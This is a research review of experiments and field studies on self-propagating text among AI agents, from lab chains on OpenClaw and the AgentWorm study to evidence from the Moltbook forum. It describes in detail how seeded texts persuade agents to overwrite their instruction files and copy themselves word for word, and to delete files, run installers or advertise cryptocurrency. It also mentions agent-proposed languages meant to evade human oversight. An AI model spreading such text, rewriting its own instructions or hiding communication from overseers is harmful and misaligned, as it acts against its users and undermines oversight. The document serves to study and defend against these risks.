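Later hosts with the text in their instruction file did almost as well as the seeded agent, while hosts with it only in other files succeeded less than a third as often. Most of that gap arose before the new agent could respond. Hosts with the text only in other files failed to pass it on in 68% of cases, often without trying.

An agent always has its instruction file in context, but it has to open any other file itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues observed that agents often missed or dismissed instructions to spread the text when those instructions were in other files.

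When hosts did pass the text on, their success rates were closer, at about 71% for those with the text in the instruction file and 55% for those with it elsewhere. If the second group had passed the text on as often as the first, about 42% of their contacts would have become hosts instead of 17%. So about two-thirds of the gap between the groups arose because the second group passed the text on less often.

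The instruction file may not have caused the whole difference, because the agents chose where to save the text. An agent that doubted the text might have saved a weaker version in a less prominent file, and might have been less inclined to spread it wherever it was saved. Researchers could test this by placing identical text in randomly chosen files.

Files other than the instruction file can also carry a text over many hops if the text is adapted to them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was often reluctant to overwrite its instruction file, and the search for texts promoting an idea found versions that spread through additional files instead. Preventing agents from editing their instructions would probably make spread harder, but the 17% figure may underestimate how well a text developed for that restriction could spread.

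New agents also turned down later hosts less often than the seeded agent. When the host passed the text on, new agents failed to adopt it 38% of the time if the host was the seeded agent and 29% of the time if it was a later host that used the instruction file. Chains that failed early contributed few later attempts, so the figures for later hosts give more weight to the texts that spread best. The lower rate therefore need not mean that the text became more persuasive as it spread.

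### How many contacts would sustain growth?

Weighting the success rates of later hosts by how common each type was gives an average transmission probability:

p = 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

At that rate, a host in this setting would need contact with more than about two new agents for the text to keep spreading. This assumes that the two types of host have the same number of contacts and keep appearing in the same proportions.

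The threshold depends heavily on where agents keep the text. If all hosts kept it in their instruction files, they would need more than 1.8 contacts each. If they all kept it in other files and still succeeded 17% of the time, they would need about six.

With a transmission probability of one half, a text can spread well through a branching network but will usually die out in a single line. If each host met only one new agent, a text would have about a 4% chance of completing five hops from the seeded agent and about a 0.1% chance of completing ten. If each host met three new agents, it would pass the text to about 1.5 of them on average (R ≈ 1.5), and the expected number of hosts would grow roughly 60-fold in ten generations. If each contact succeeded or failed independently, about 23% of outbreaks that began with a single later host would still eventually die out by chance.

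Each contact in this experiment was a private conversation in which each agent had ten turns, so two contacts may be harder to reach than they sound, even for an agent that wakes every half hour. Seeing another agent's post on a forum is a much weaker kind of contact, and the researchers searched for text that spread through posts alone on a simulated social network but found none. The experiment also cannot show how long a generation would take elsewhere, because the software arranged each meeting.

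### Limits of the 50% estimate

The agents in the chain had little to do. They started in an almost empty workspace and were told that another agent was connected, which encouraged them to talk. Agents with tasks spread the texts less. Most personal and coding agents have a user's work to finish and may never hold a long conversation with an unfamiliar agent.

The agents could also rewrite part of their own system prompt, which OpenClaw allows but other software may not. The 88% of later hosts that used the instruction file depended on this ability. Long contexts could also change the result, because a self-propagating text would have to compete with far more material, but the researchers did not test them in detail.

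The researchers searched for self-propagating texts and kept only those that survived a five-hop test, so the 50% estimate does not describe ordinary messages, or even average attempts to write self-propagating ones. A search for a text that would make agents reveal secrets failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the researchers did little to optimise their search, and a better one might find texts that spread more easily.

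Most of the experiments used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers chose because they were fast and relatively susceptible. Some other models resisted almost completely. If only half of the agents in a population could become hosts, p would fall from 50% to 25%, and each host would need more than four contacts, instead of more than two, for the text to keep spreading. This assumes that agents meet at random. If susceptible agents mostly met each other, for example because a company ran one model throughout its network, the threshold within that group could remain close to two.

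Every contact in the chain was also with an agent that had never seen the text, so the estimate doesn't account for the shortage of new hosts that eventually slows any spread. It leaves out repeated meetings too, which could give a host more chances to persuade an agent that had refused.

### Two other experiments from 2026

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested malicious self-propagating text on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network (*AgentWorm*, previously titled *ClawWorm*). Across five models, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded, and repeated attempts raised the success rate for every model. In chains of up to five hops, text that agents had to write out again lasted 3.0 hops on average, while text carried by a link or an installable package lasted 4.1 to 4.8. Text went further when it did not rely on a model to reproduce it, which supports the distinction between copying by software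 and copying by choice.

A pattern can also affect later agents without any agent stating it. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first of six agents to favour a number that its model associated with a particular animal. The agents' messages never named the animal, but later agents still chose it more often than usual. For lions, the rate averaged 427 times normal in the first agent and 3.1 times normal in the last. Conversations about random numbers also raised the rate, and the last agent's rate was only about twice what those produced. A similar test of truthfulness found differences of less than two percentage points. The models were small, and a chain of six agents is too short to show whether the remaining effect would level off or disappear.

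## How faithfully do models copy what they pass on?

Selection can build on an improvement only if copies keep it. If hosts rewrite a text so freely that a useful phrase disappears after one or two copies, the phrase never spreads through the population, and faster copying only makes it disappear sooner. This is the main theoretical objection to the idea that agents will intensify selection on text. Biologists can calculate how much copying error selection can tolerate.

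### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a self-replicating molecule must copy itself to keep the information it carries. His result, the error threshold, also applies to text. Suppose that hosts of one version make s copies for every copy that hosts of its rivals make, and let Q be the chance that a copy comes out intact. The better version persists only if

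s × Q > 1

Below that value, copying errors turn the better version into worse ones faster than its advantage can replace the lost copies. The better version becomes rarer even though its remaining hosts still spread it better than other hosts spread its rivals.

In the gardening-club example, s is 4 and Q is 0.8, so the product is 3.2 and the "Check this" label persists easily. But that label is a single phrase, and longer patterns are more fragile because every part that matters has to survive. Suppose a prompt spreads well only if it has all ten of its clauses, and each clause has a 95% chance of surviving a copy. Then Q is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, and s must exceed 1.67. Hosts of the full prompt would have to make about two-thirds more copies than hosts of damaged versions to keep the full prompt in circulation.

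| Chance that each clause survives a copy | Chance that all ten survive (Q) | s needed for ten clauses | Longest prompt that a 10% advantage can maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1 clause |
| 99% | 0.90 | 1.11 | 9 clauses |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 1.01 | 95 clauses |

The last column uses the same 10% advantage that produced a 3,000-fold gain over 84 generations of perfect copying. If each clause survives copying only 95% of the time, that advantage is too small to keep even a two-clause text intact over many generations.

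These figures depend on hosts losing clauses independently. An average retention rate of 95% could instead mean that 95% of hosts paste the whole prompt and the other 5% garble all of it. Q would then be 0.95 however long the prompt was. We therefore can't infer much about Q from an average retention rate unless we know that the losses are scattered.

The threshold is also separate from the condition that R exceed 1, because a text can keep gaining hosts while losing every detail that distinguished it from other texts.

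### What a hundred retellings leave

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 agents running Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. In one study, they marked 26 details in a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries. They ran the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 details survived, and the story shrank to about 50 words.

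Nearly all of the loss happened in the first 20 retellings. It was equivalent to a steady loss of about 5% per retelling over those 20 steps, which is close to the first row of the table. But some details survived much better than others. The name of the city survived in every chain, while hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one retelling. Under these conditions, a pattern could survive many retellings if its appeal depended on a name, but would disappear almost at once if it depended on a careful qualification.

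After the first 20 steps the stories changed little, so models relayed a short, simplified text quite accurately. The early losses were partly due to the instruction, which asked for the important parts. The study therefore measures what models keep when they pass on the gist, so it probably understates how well they can copy.

Retelling can also change the facts. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a news item began with a lorry driver fined because slabs had fallen off his vehicle and hit a car. It ended with a small car receiving compensation after a collision with a rock. For news articles, factual accuracy fell roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. Lower temperature (a setting that makes a model's output less random) and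 stricter prompts reduced the damage. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The influence of temperature and prompts is more likely to have persisted.

The most recent evidence comes from agents that brief their successors. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In the basic chain, each of eight agents played one "life" in a world and then wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent. For comparison, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. Depending on the model, the notes failed to pass on between 19% and 48% of what the model gained from its history. After eight generations, the chains did about as well as the single agent did after two and a half to four lives.

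Most of this loss came from summarising summaries. When the writer of each note could read the full record of every earlier life, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, in the worlds where each model had lost most. Agents that received the full record instead of a note did about as well as the single agent. A pattern should therefore last longer in a file that agents reread than in a summary that each agent rewrites from the previous one.

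Liu also checked the notes fact by fact. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 89% of the correct facts from one note to the next, and GPT-6 Astra kept 87%. If a text had ten clauses and each had an 88% chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survived (Q) would be 0.28, so s would have to exceed 3.6. That threshold is high, but the models also had to fit news of their own lives into the same 300 characters, which left less room for the old facts.

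Agents repeated false statements less often than true ones, probably because they could test a claim by playing the game. The next note repeated a false statement in 60% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and 49% for GPT-6 Astra. A claim that no agent can test, such as one about an agent's inner life, would not be filtered this way.

### Attraction instead of inheritance

Researchers saw model text settle into stable forms well before agents were in wide use. In 2024, Stenzel and colleagues fed models their own output and counted a run as settled once the same text had come back at least four times at regular intervals. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, settled after a median of 13 steps, and one with 1.1 billion parameters after a median of 21. Mistral 7B took 191 steps on average. When the two smaller models shared a pool of five prompts, new texts eventually differed from the ones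 they replaced by only about two characters. Many of these new texts offered help or praised a balanced lifestyle.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed an explanation for stable culture that does not depend on accurate copying, even though the result can look like successful copying. He argued that people rebuild an idea each time from what they hear and what they already know. If their changes lean the same way, different versions drift towards one form, called an attractor. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) applied this theory to chains of language models. According to the paper, if an attractor exists, a broad range of starting texts should converge on it. Mohamed and colleagues report that the study tracked the length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity of texts as models rephrased them, continued them or took inspiration from them.

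The difference matters because attraction can look like inheritance. If every model pulls text towards the same form, a copy resembles its parent only because both resemble that form, and it resembles unrelated versions just as closely. A version that left ten times as many copies as its rivals would then not make its own traits any more common. Selection would have no inherited differences to act on, just as in the case where one copy in five had the gardening club's label whatever its parent looked like.

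Ghafouri and Ferrara's second study comes close to testing this. They wrote ten short texts that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The texts ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 retellings, the tentative texts had become firmer and the confident ones milder, so that all scored around 4.4 and 98.5% of the variance between them had disappeared. Selection between texts cannot have caused this convergence, because each text had exactly one successor at every step and no version could leave more copies than another. The models' own tendencies can explain it.

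Texts that began as assertive still ended slightly higher than those that began as hedged, at about 4.5 compared with 4.3. The difference was small but statistically clear.

Texts can also converge strongly over 100 retellings when each retelling closely resembles the one before it. The gap between the more hedged half of the texts and the more assertive half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. If every retelling had closed the gap by the same proportion, each would have removed about 2.5% of what remained. The early retellings probably removed more, since the paper describes rapid change followed by stability across its studies.

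Attraction and selection can act on the same text at once. Suppose that a copy keeps a fraction h of its parent's distance from the attractor, and that hosts prefer assertive versions enough to move the average by S points in each generation. The two forces balance at a distance from the attractor of

h × S / (1 − h)

If S is 0.1 points and h is 0.975, selection can hold the population 3.9 points away from the attractor. If h is 0.5, meaning each retelling removes half of the difference, selection can hold it only 0.1 points away. So even when there is an attractor, selection can move text a long way if h is close to 1.

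### An experiment that would separate them

A test should start with several versions of a text and have each copied the same number of times. Researchers could then check whether each copy resembles its parent more than it resembles the same model's copies of other versions. The best features to track are arbitrary ones, such as an invented word at the end of each message. A model might add a numbered list or a friendly greeting without having seen one, but it would hardly ever produce the same invented word by chance.

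The researchers could next split the versions into two populations with the same starting mix, giving more successors to assertive texts in one and to hedged texts in the other. If copies inherit assertiveness, the two populations will come to differ in how assertive they are, whereas they will end up equally assertive if attraction is all that matters. If a gap appears, the researchers could go back to giving every text the same number of successors and estimate h from how fast the gap closes.

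This would show that text can respond to selection, but the researchers would still be selecting it. To test whether agents select text themselves, the experiment would have to let them decide which messages to pass on. A control group would pass on the same number of messages, picked at random. Running both groups with several models would show whether text in a mixed population diverges or still converges on one form. No experiment described so far includes all these steps.

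### When the message fades but keeps spreading

In the agent chains run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some texts kept spreading after losing their original meaning. An agent could count as a host even if the original idea was gone. The researchers separately asked each host questions designed to draw out the idea and scored the answers from 0 to 2. For some texts, this score fell towards zero over successive hops while the share of new agents that became hosts held steady.

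The changes could be drastic. A text about the supremacy of AI turned into a plan to keep a framework running until humans decided its purpose. One about American dominance ended as a remark on the agents' processor and operating system. Another, about AI rights, lost its position on rights and kept only the custom of acknowledging the next agent in the chain.

Papadopoulos and colleagues describe two ways that agents changed the text they passed on. Agents merged it with their default instructions, which tell them to be helpful. They also retold it in their own words, often in a form that other agents would find easier to accept. Both changes push different texts in a similar direction, as an attractor would.

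The error threshold helps to explain why the ideology faded but the spreading continued. An agent that dropped the ideology could still pass on the rest, so keeping it brought no advantage. That puts s at 1, where any copying error is enough to make the ideology fade. If a milder version is easier to accept, s is below 1 and the ideology fades faster. An agent that dropped the instruction to spread the text usually left no further copies, so that instruction stayed common among the surviving hosts.

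This is good evidence that a text can keep its function after its original content is lost, which answers part of the objection about fidelity. The design explains part of the result, because agents that had lost the instruction to spread did not go on to the next hop. But later hosts in these chains recruited new agents as often as earlier ones had, which the design did not guarantee.

It is harder to tell whether the function was inherited. Agents that start with an empty memory and a stranger to talk to might write about continuity and leave messages for their successors even if they inherited nothing. Chains that began with an ordinary greeting would provide a baseline for how often that happens.

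### Exact copying

An agent with file tools can copy a file character by character instead of retelling it. This removes a difficulty that Eigen found in the early history of life. A molecule had to be long to encode the machinery for accurate copying, but it could not grow long until copying was accurate. The agent's software already has the copying machinery, so a text pattern does not need to encode it. A single clause that gets the agent to use that machinery can keep all the other clauses intact.

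Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a new search for texts that would keep their ideology over two hops. It repeatedly found texts with instructions for the host to reproduce some or all of the text word for word. The researchers compare these texts to quines, programs that print their own source code. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its whole instruction file with such a text. Exact copying did not always work, and many texts that scored well over two hops lost their ideology in longer chains.

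The researchers built this pressure into the search by scoring candidates on how well the idea survived. Agents left to themselves would have no such scoring, so an idea would gain from exact copying only if it helped the text spread. Exact copying should more generally help by protecting the wording that persuades new hosts, as it did for the texts that asked agents to carry out an action.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested how much copies would change by running their four action texts for 20 hops, with 20 new agents at each hop. Between sessions they deleted every file except the instruction file, so each text could spread only through that file. All four texts reached the last hop. The researchers then measured what share of the six-word sequences in each copy also appeared in the original.

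Two of the texts, one that changed how software labelled saved code and one that deleted files, stayed largely the same. Altered versions appeared but soon died out, and most copies at hop 20 were identical to the original. The text that led agents to run an installer lost much of its wording early on and then changed little. Versions of the cryptocurrency advertisement split into two groups, one that drifted slowly and one that no longer resembled the original. Some late versions included a statement that later hosts were free to change the text, which would lower fidelity further.

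Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the versions that had survived to hop 20 with the originals, testing each on 50 new agents. Some altered versions of the advertisement and the installer text spread better than the originals. This is the closest result so far to adaptation without anyone scoring the candidates, although the researchers still decided how many agents each host would meet. The evidence is thin because, with 50 trials and a success rate near one half, the standard error is about seven percentage points, and picking the best of several versions exaggerates the gain. Repeating the test with new agents and more trials would show how much of the improvement is real.

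In these results, the texts that hosts copied almost perfectly had little variation for selection to act on, and better versions appeared only where copying was less accurate. Adaptation needs enough copying errors to produce new versions, but not so many that the good ones are lost.

Fidelity depends on the setting too. On the researchers' simulated social network, an agent that adopted a text from a post had also read many unrelated posts, which affected what it wrote. One text described a simple custom for welcoming new members, but an agent that adopted it wrote a long reflection on what it means to arrive, with the custom buried inside. None of the reposts led another agent to adopt the text. The researchers got around this only by having a program do the copying, by overwriting the agent's instruction file. With that help, about 60% of attempts on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded over the single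 hop they tested.

### Codes that newcomers can learn

Agents can also pass on patterns that are nothing like a model's usual output. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to treat an imaginary alien. One could see the symptoms and the other knew the treatments. Every character they sent used up a second of their limited time. When time was short and the agents could discuss their performance between rounds, strong models replaced ordinary English with compact codes. The codes differed between runs, even with the same model.

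After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the agent that saw the symptoms with a newcomer. The newcomer could read up to ten earlier rounds of messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on the code. Each extra round of history raised the new pair's success rate by about 1.7 percentage points on average. Newcomers also asked what particular symbols meant, which let them correct mistakes in a way that a chain of retellings doesn't allow.

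Some codes were much easier to pass on than others. With one code from GPT-5.4, the original pair succeeded in 85% of rounds and the pair with a newcomer in 97%. With one from Claude Opus 4.7, success fell from 94% to 55%. The difference did not seem to depend on how closely the codes resembled English. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model that never developed its own code, learned some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's codes but used them less well.

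These codes work much like the invented word in the proposed experiment. A newcomer could not have reached a particular pair's code by drifting towards its own defaults, so what it learned must have come from that pair's messages. Some codes also passed to new agents better than others, and selection needs that kind of variation.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation adds to what it inherited. Their experiment shows those ingredients but not the accumulation itself. They replaced only one agent, once, and its partner still knew the code and could answer questions. Both agents also had a practical reason to learn the code, because they failed the task if they misunderstood each other. If a text gave agents no such benefit, something else would have to make them copy it accurately.

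### Copying that evolved

In the work described so far, the agents' copying ability came from their developers. In *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, Guttenberg and Rosa (2021) asked whether accurate copying could arise by itself. Their agents were very small neural networks on a grid of 1,024 sites, and their messages were strings of 30 binary symbols. At each step, an agent picked one of the messages it had received and produced its own, which could be completely different.

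Agents could also "promote" their neighbours, and were most likely to promote those whose messages they had paid attention to. A promoted agent overwrote a neighbour's network with a slightly mutated copy of its own. Agents whose messages attracted attention therefore left more descendants.

Accurate copying emerged under these conditions. In three runs of the full system, the most common message peaked at 446 to 496 copies, and 16 to 43 different messages exceeded 40 copies. New messages kept displacing old ones. When agents promoted neighbours at random instead, no message exceeded 81 copies in any run. When the networks differed at random and could not evolve, no message exceeded six.

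The researchers had given the networks a direct connection that made each output resemble the message the agent had just read. Without this connection, one message still reached 454 copies, but only four messages passed 40. The bias towards copying therefore affected how many different messages could coexist more than whether messages could spread.

Unlike these networks, language-model agents have weights that stay fixed in use, so messages cannot produce better hosts unless text from agents enters training, for example when someone fine-tunes a model to reproduce a persona. The simulation's condition in which every site had the same fixed network is a closer match for agents today. In that condition, nine messages exceeded 40 copies and the most common reached 153, but the variety of messages soon stopped growing. Many agents running on one model could similarly keep a few patterns in circulation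 without steadily producing new ones.

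## Has text spread this way on a social network for AI agents?

Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, is the largest public setting so far in which text could pass between agents outside a laboratory. In early 2026, hundreds of accounts there tried to start self-propagating texts. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for the results of these attempts. They found that some agents copied what they had read, but no text clearly kept spreading from one ordinary agent to the next. The evidence is hard to interpret because people controlled many of the accounts and the agents had similar models and instructions.

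### A forum that agents check on a schedule

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on January 28, 2026. It works much like Reddit, except that agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent joins by installing a set of instructions called a skill, which tells it to add Moltbook to its list of recurring tasks. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and follows the steps in it, which include reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) gives the interval as four hours or more. The two papers may differ because the instructions changed, since *Form Without Function* reports six changes to them in 40 days.

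Moltbook's operators can use the downloaded file to change what thousands of agents do without any agent influencing another. Between February 4 and 6, comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day. A week later, agents were writing up to 148,897 posts a day but fewer than 10,000 comments. After March 1, daily posts halved. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace all three shifts to new instructions. Rate limits and content filters took effect immediately, while agents ignored advice such as upvoting good posts until it became a step in the checklist.

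Registrations grew much faster than activity. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that five days after Schlicht began work on the site, it claimed to have 1.5 million agents, which had written about 124,000 posts. Even if every post came from a different agent, more than nine in ten agents had never posted.

Meta announced on March 10 that it was buying Moltbook (Associated Press, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). The deal took Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr to Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. The site is still running. In June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000 had a verified human owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) covers more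 than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts up to March 9, so most of Moltbook's posts date from after the weeks that researchers have studied most closely.

### Who was posting

Soon after the launch, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. The records linked the 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, or 88 agents per account on average. Ning Li recounts that one person could register agents in an automated loop, and that the open database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

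This affects how to count hosts. If one person gives 88 agents the same instruction, the 88 matching posts reflect a single human decision, and no text has passed between agents. Some accounts could not have been hosts because they run scripts that post fixed text without reading the feed.

But agents could still spread a text that a person wrote. Most of the argument about Moltbook has been about where texts originated, which is a separate question from who copied them later.

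### What the timing of posts shows

Ning Li tried to separate scheduled agents from those that people prompted by measuring how regularly each account posted. An agent on a timer should leave similar gaps between posts, while a person may prompt an agent at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean to get the coefficient of variation. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same mean, give well above 1. Li treats accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

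The data cover 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 of the agents had written the five posts the method requires. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also identified the first account to post on each of six themes that had attracted press attention, including AI consciousness, hostility to humans and a religion called Crustafarianism. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account.

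The percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. Suppose an agent wakes on a perfect schedule but posts at only a fraction q of its wake-ups, chosen at random. Its coefficient of variation is then

√(1 − q)

This score is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts at one wake-up in ten scores 0.95, even if nobody ever prompts it.

Interruptions raise the score further. Li says Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, but the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. One gap of 44 hours among 29 gaps of four hours gives a coefficient of about 1.3. If the calculation included the shutdown, it could have put agents that were otherwise perfectly regular in the human-influenced group. The 15.3% figure may therefore greatly understate the share of accounts that ran on a schedule.

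A regular posting schedule is also weak evidence that an agent chose its own words, because a script that posts the same advertisement every hour would get a very low score and count as autonomous.

Li relied mainly on the shutdown to validate the method. Moltbook had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concluded that human-operated agents had returned first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% around the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did, which conflicts with the first explanation. Li acknowledges having no sample of accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted to check the method against. The timing categories also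 did not correlate with post content or owner profiles.

All six themes became less common after the restart. Posts hostile to humans fell most, from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts. Li infers that people had been keeping these themes going. That is plausible, but interest could also have faded over the same days because the themes were no longer new, even if no one had withdrawn support.

The study gives good reasons to doubt that the famous posts show what agents do unprompted, but it provides much less evidence about whether agents copied those posts.

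### Whether agents influenced each other

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs that taking part in Moltbook, which then had about 2.6 million registered agents, changed what agents wrote. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared posts from different days. After an initial burst, the average post hardly changed, while individual posts remained very different from each other. Phrases of up to five words kept appearing and disappearing at a steady rate, and the researchers found no sign that a common vocabulary was becoming dominant.

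Agents also barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and no account stayed influential for long. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence" and suggest that what an agent writes about depends on its model or initial prompt. Many agents drawing independently on similar models would produce much the same pattern. However, the method could miss a sentence that agents add to the end of unrelated posts, because it could spread widely while barely changing each post's overall meaning.

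Zerhoudi and colleagues found little sustained conversation in a larger dataset of 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments. Most authors (91.4%) never returned to their own threads, and in 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Ning Li found 1.1% in a smaller sample. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison with Reddit, also describes most exchanges on Moltbook as one-way broadcasts.

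A host on Moltbook therefore had little chance to persuade anyone. In the laboratory chains, a host could answer a new agent's doubts over ten turns, but authors on Moltbook usually did not reply to comments. About 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post, so many commenters may not have engaged with the text. Votes also did little to favour one text over another, because 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

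De Marzo and colleagues found more resemblance to human forums. A small share of posts drew much of the attention, and interest in a post faded over time in a way that suggests limited attention. Dawkins thought that memes compete for attention. But attention is only the first step in copying, and a post that no agent repeats has an R of zero, however many agents read it.

One of Ning Li's measurements comes closer to testing how well text survives in conversation. It compares the lengths of posts and replies in 267 threads with at least two levels of replies. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, length fell from 119 words in the opening post to 65 in the first level of replies and 16 in the second. In threads started by autonomous accounts, it went from 67 to 68 and then 38. Li interprets the decline as a forgetting mechanism in AI dialogue, but word counts are a poor measure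 of forgetting because a reply of any length can repeat or ignore the most important phrase.

### Many copies from one source

Much of the text on Moltbook existed in many copies. Ning Li cites earlier research that found about a third of all messages were duplicates of popular templates. About half of the 1.4 million posts that Papadopoulos and colleagues examined mentioned mbc-20, a token that spammers promoted in a sustained campaign. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected a similar dataset in which only 10% of posts were flagged as spam, so most of the campaign probably went unflagged. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity on the site and profiles two dedicated spam campaigns.

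One operator's script can post the same text from hundreds of accounts without any agent reading a post, so duplicates alone don't show that agents copied each other. Ning Li found four accounts that had written 131,399 comments, about 32% of those in the initial sample. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Nearly all of their comments with usable timestamps came on February 5, and their share of comments then dropped to 0.5%. These comments came during the peak that Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to new instructions, so the instructions may not explain the whole peak.

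Shared instructions can also make a phrase look as if it spread from agent to agent. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts used "my human" for an agent's owner, and afterwards 4.4% did. Moltbook's skill file suggested that agents write about something they had helped their human with, so Li classed the phrase as suggested by the platform. An agent could have picked it up from the file without seeing another agent use it. Some agents may also have learned it from posts, but we can't tell how many from the phrase's frequency.

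### Norms, languages and a religion

Some researchers have seen the beginnings of a culture on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues summarise two such studies. Lin and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 agents and found that the agents formed communities around themes without human direction. Manik and Wang found that about 18% of 39,026 posts contained language that encouraged action. They also found few toxic responses, which they took as a sign that the agents were regulating each other. In October 2026, Beltoft and colleagues published an analysis of more than 500 posts that proposed new languages for agents, some to save tokens and others to evade human oversight.

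These studies describe regularities on Moltbook that a purely dismissive account would miss, but the regularities could have arisen without transmission. Developers train models to avoid toxic replies, so agents could have had that norm before they joined. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of the communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions, so the communities were less distinct than their names suggested. A proposal for a language shows only what one agent wrote. Transmission would be evident if other agents began to write in the language, as the newcomers in the alien-treatment experiment did with their partners' codes.

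Crustafarianism is a stronger candidate. Its founding post appeared on January 29, a day after Moltbook opened, and offered agents places as prophets. The author posted at irregular intervals, and Ning Li considers the deliberately absurd text typical of human writing. Agents also had reasons to write about crustaceans without reading that post, because OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and Moltbook's name also refers to moulting. Jokes about claws and shells are therefore weak evidence of copying. Links to the religion's website and use of its distinctive vocabulary are better evidence, because two agents would be unlikely to invent them independently.

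### The search for self-propagating posts

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a public collection of Moltbook posts up to March 18, 2026 for texts containing requests for agents to pass them on. They narrowed the collection in stages.

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Full collection | About 1.4 million |
| After removing posts that mentioned mbc-20 | About 700,000 |
| After a search for keywords about reposting, changing instruction files or obeying commands | About 35,000 |
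| After a language model judged which posts were real attempts to spread | About 2,000, by some 400 authors |

They then looked for copies of these texts by searching for the same links or unusual names, for matching sequences of ten words, and for posts with a similar overall meaning. The last method could find a paraphrase that shared no long phrase with the original. All three methods produced essentially the same groups of posts.

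One account or a handful of accounts had written most of the posts in each of several groups that at first looked like successful spread. Reposts by other agents made up a small part of each group.

The main example was an advertisement for a forum called askmoltys. It contained instructions for agents to post there, attach the invitation to their future posts and save the rule in memory. It therefore had the parts that a self-propagating text would seem to need, including a way to persist after a session ended. Seven accounts posted it at closely synchronised intervals, and Papadopoulos and colleagues think one person probably controlled them all. Some other agents followed the instructions and reposted it, but their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts did.

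The researchers conclude that the text travelled one hop at most. Their timeline is strong evidence against sustained growth, because with R above 1 the other agents would have kept spreading the text after the seven accounts stopped. It is weaker evidence that the text never made a second hop. If 20 agents were reposting the text when the seven accounts stopped, and each generation took four hours, an R of 0.5 would bring the expected number of new hosts below one within 20 hours, which could easily look like an immediate stop. With an R of 0.9, the decline would take nearly five days and should be easier to see.

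The security company Zenity also counted agents that acted on a post, but this too measures only the first hop.

Crustafarianism was the partial exception. One account wrote most of the posts about it, but other agents contributed more than in the other groups and continued for a short time after the main account slowed down. Agents could also run an installation command that automatically replaced their instruction file and memory with the religion's text. This does not seem to have started a chain of copying, since fewer than ten of the posts containing the command came from other agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that Crustafarianism was popular among people online, so owners who had found the website may have relayed some of it.

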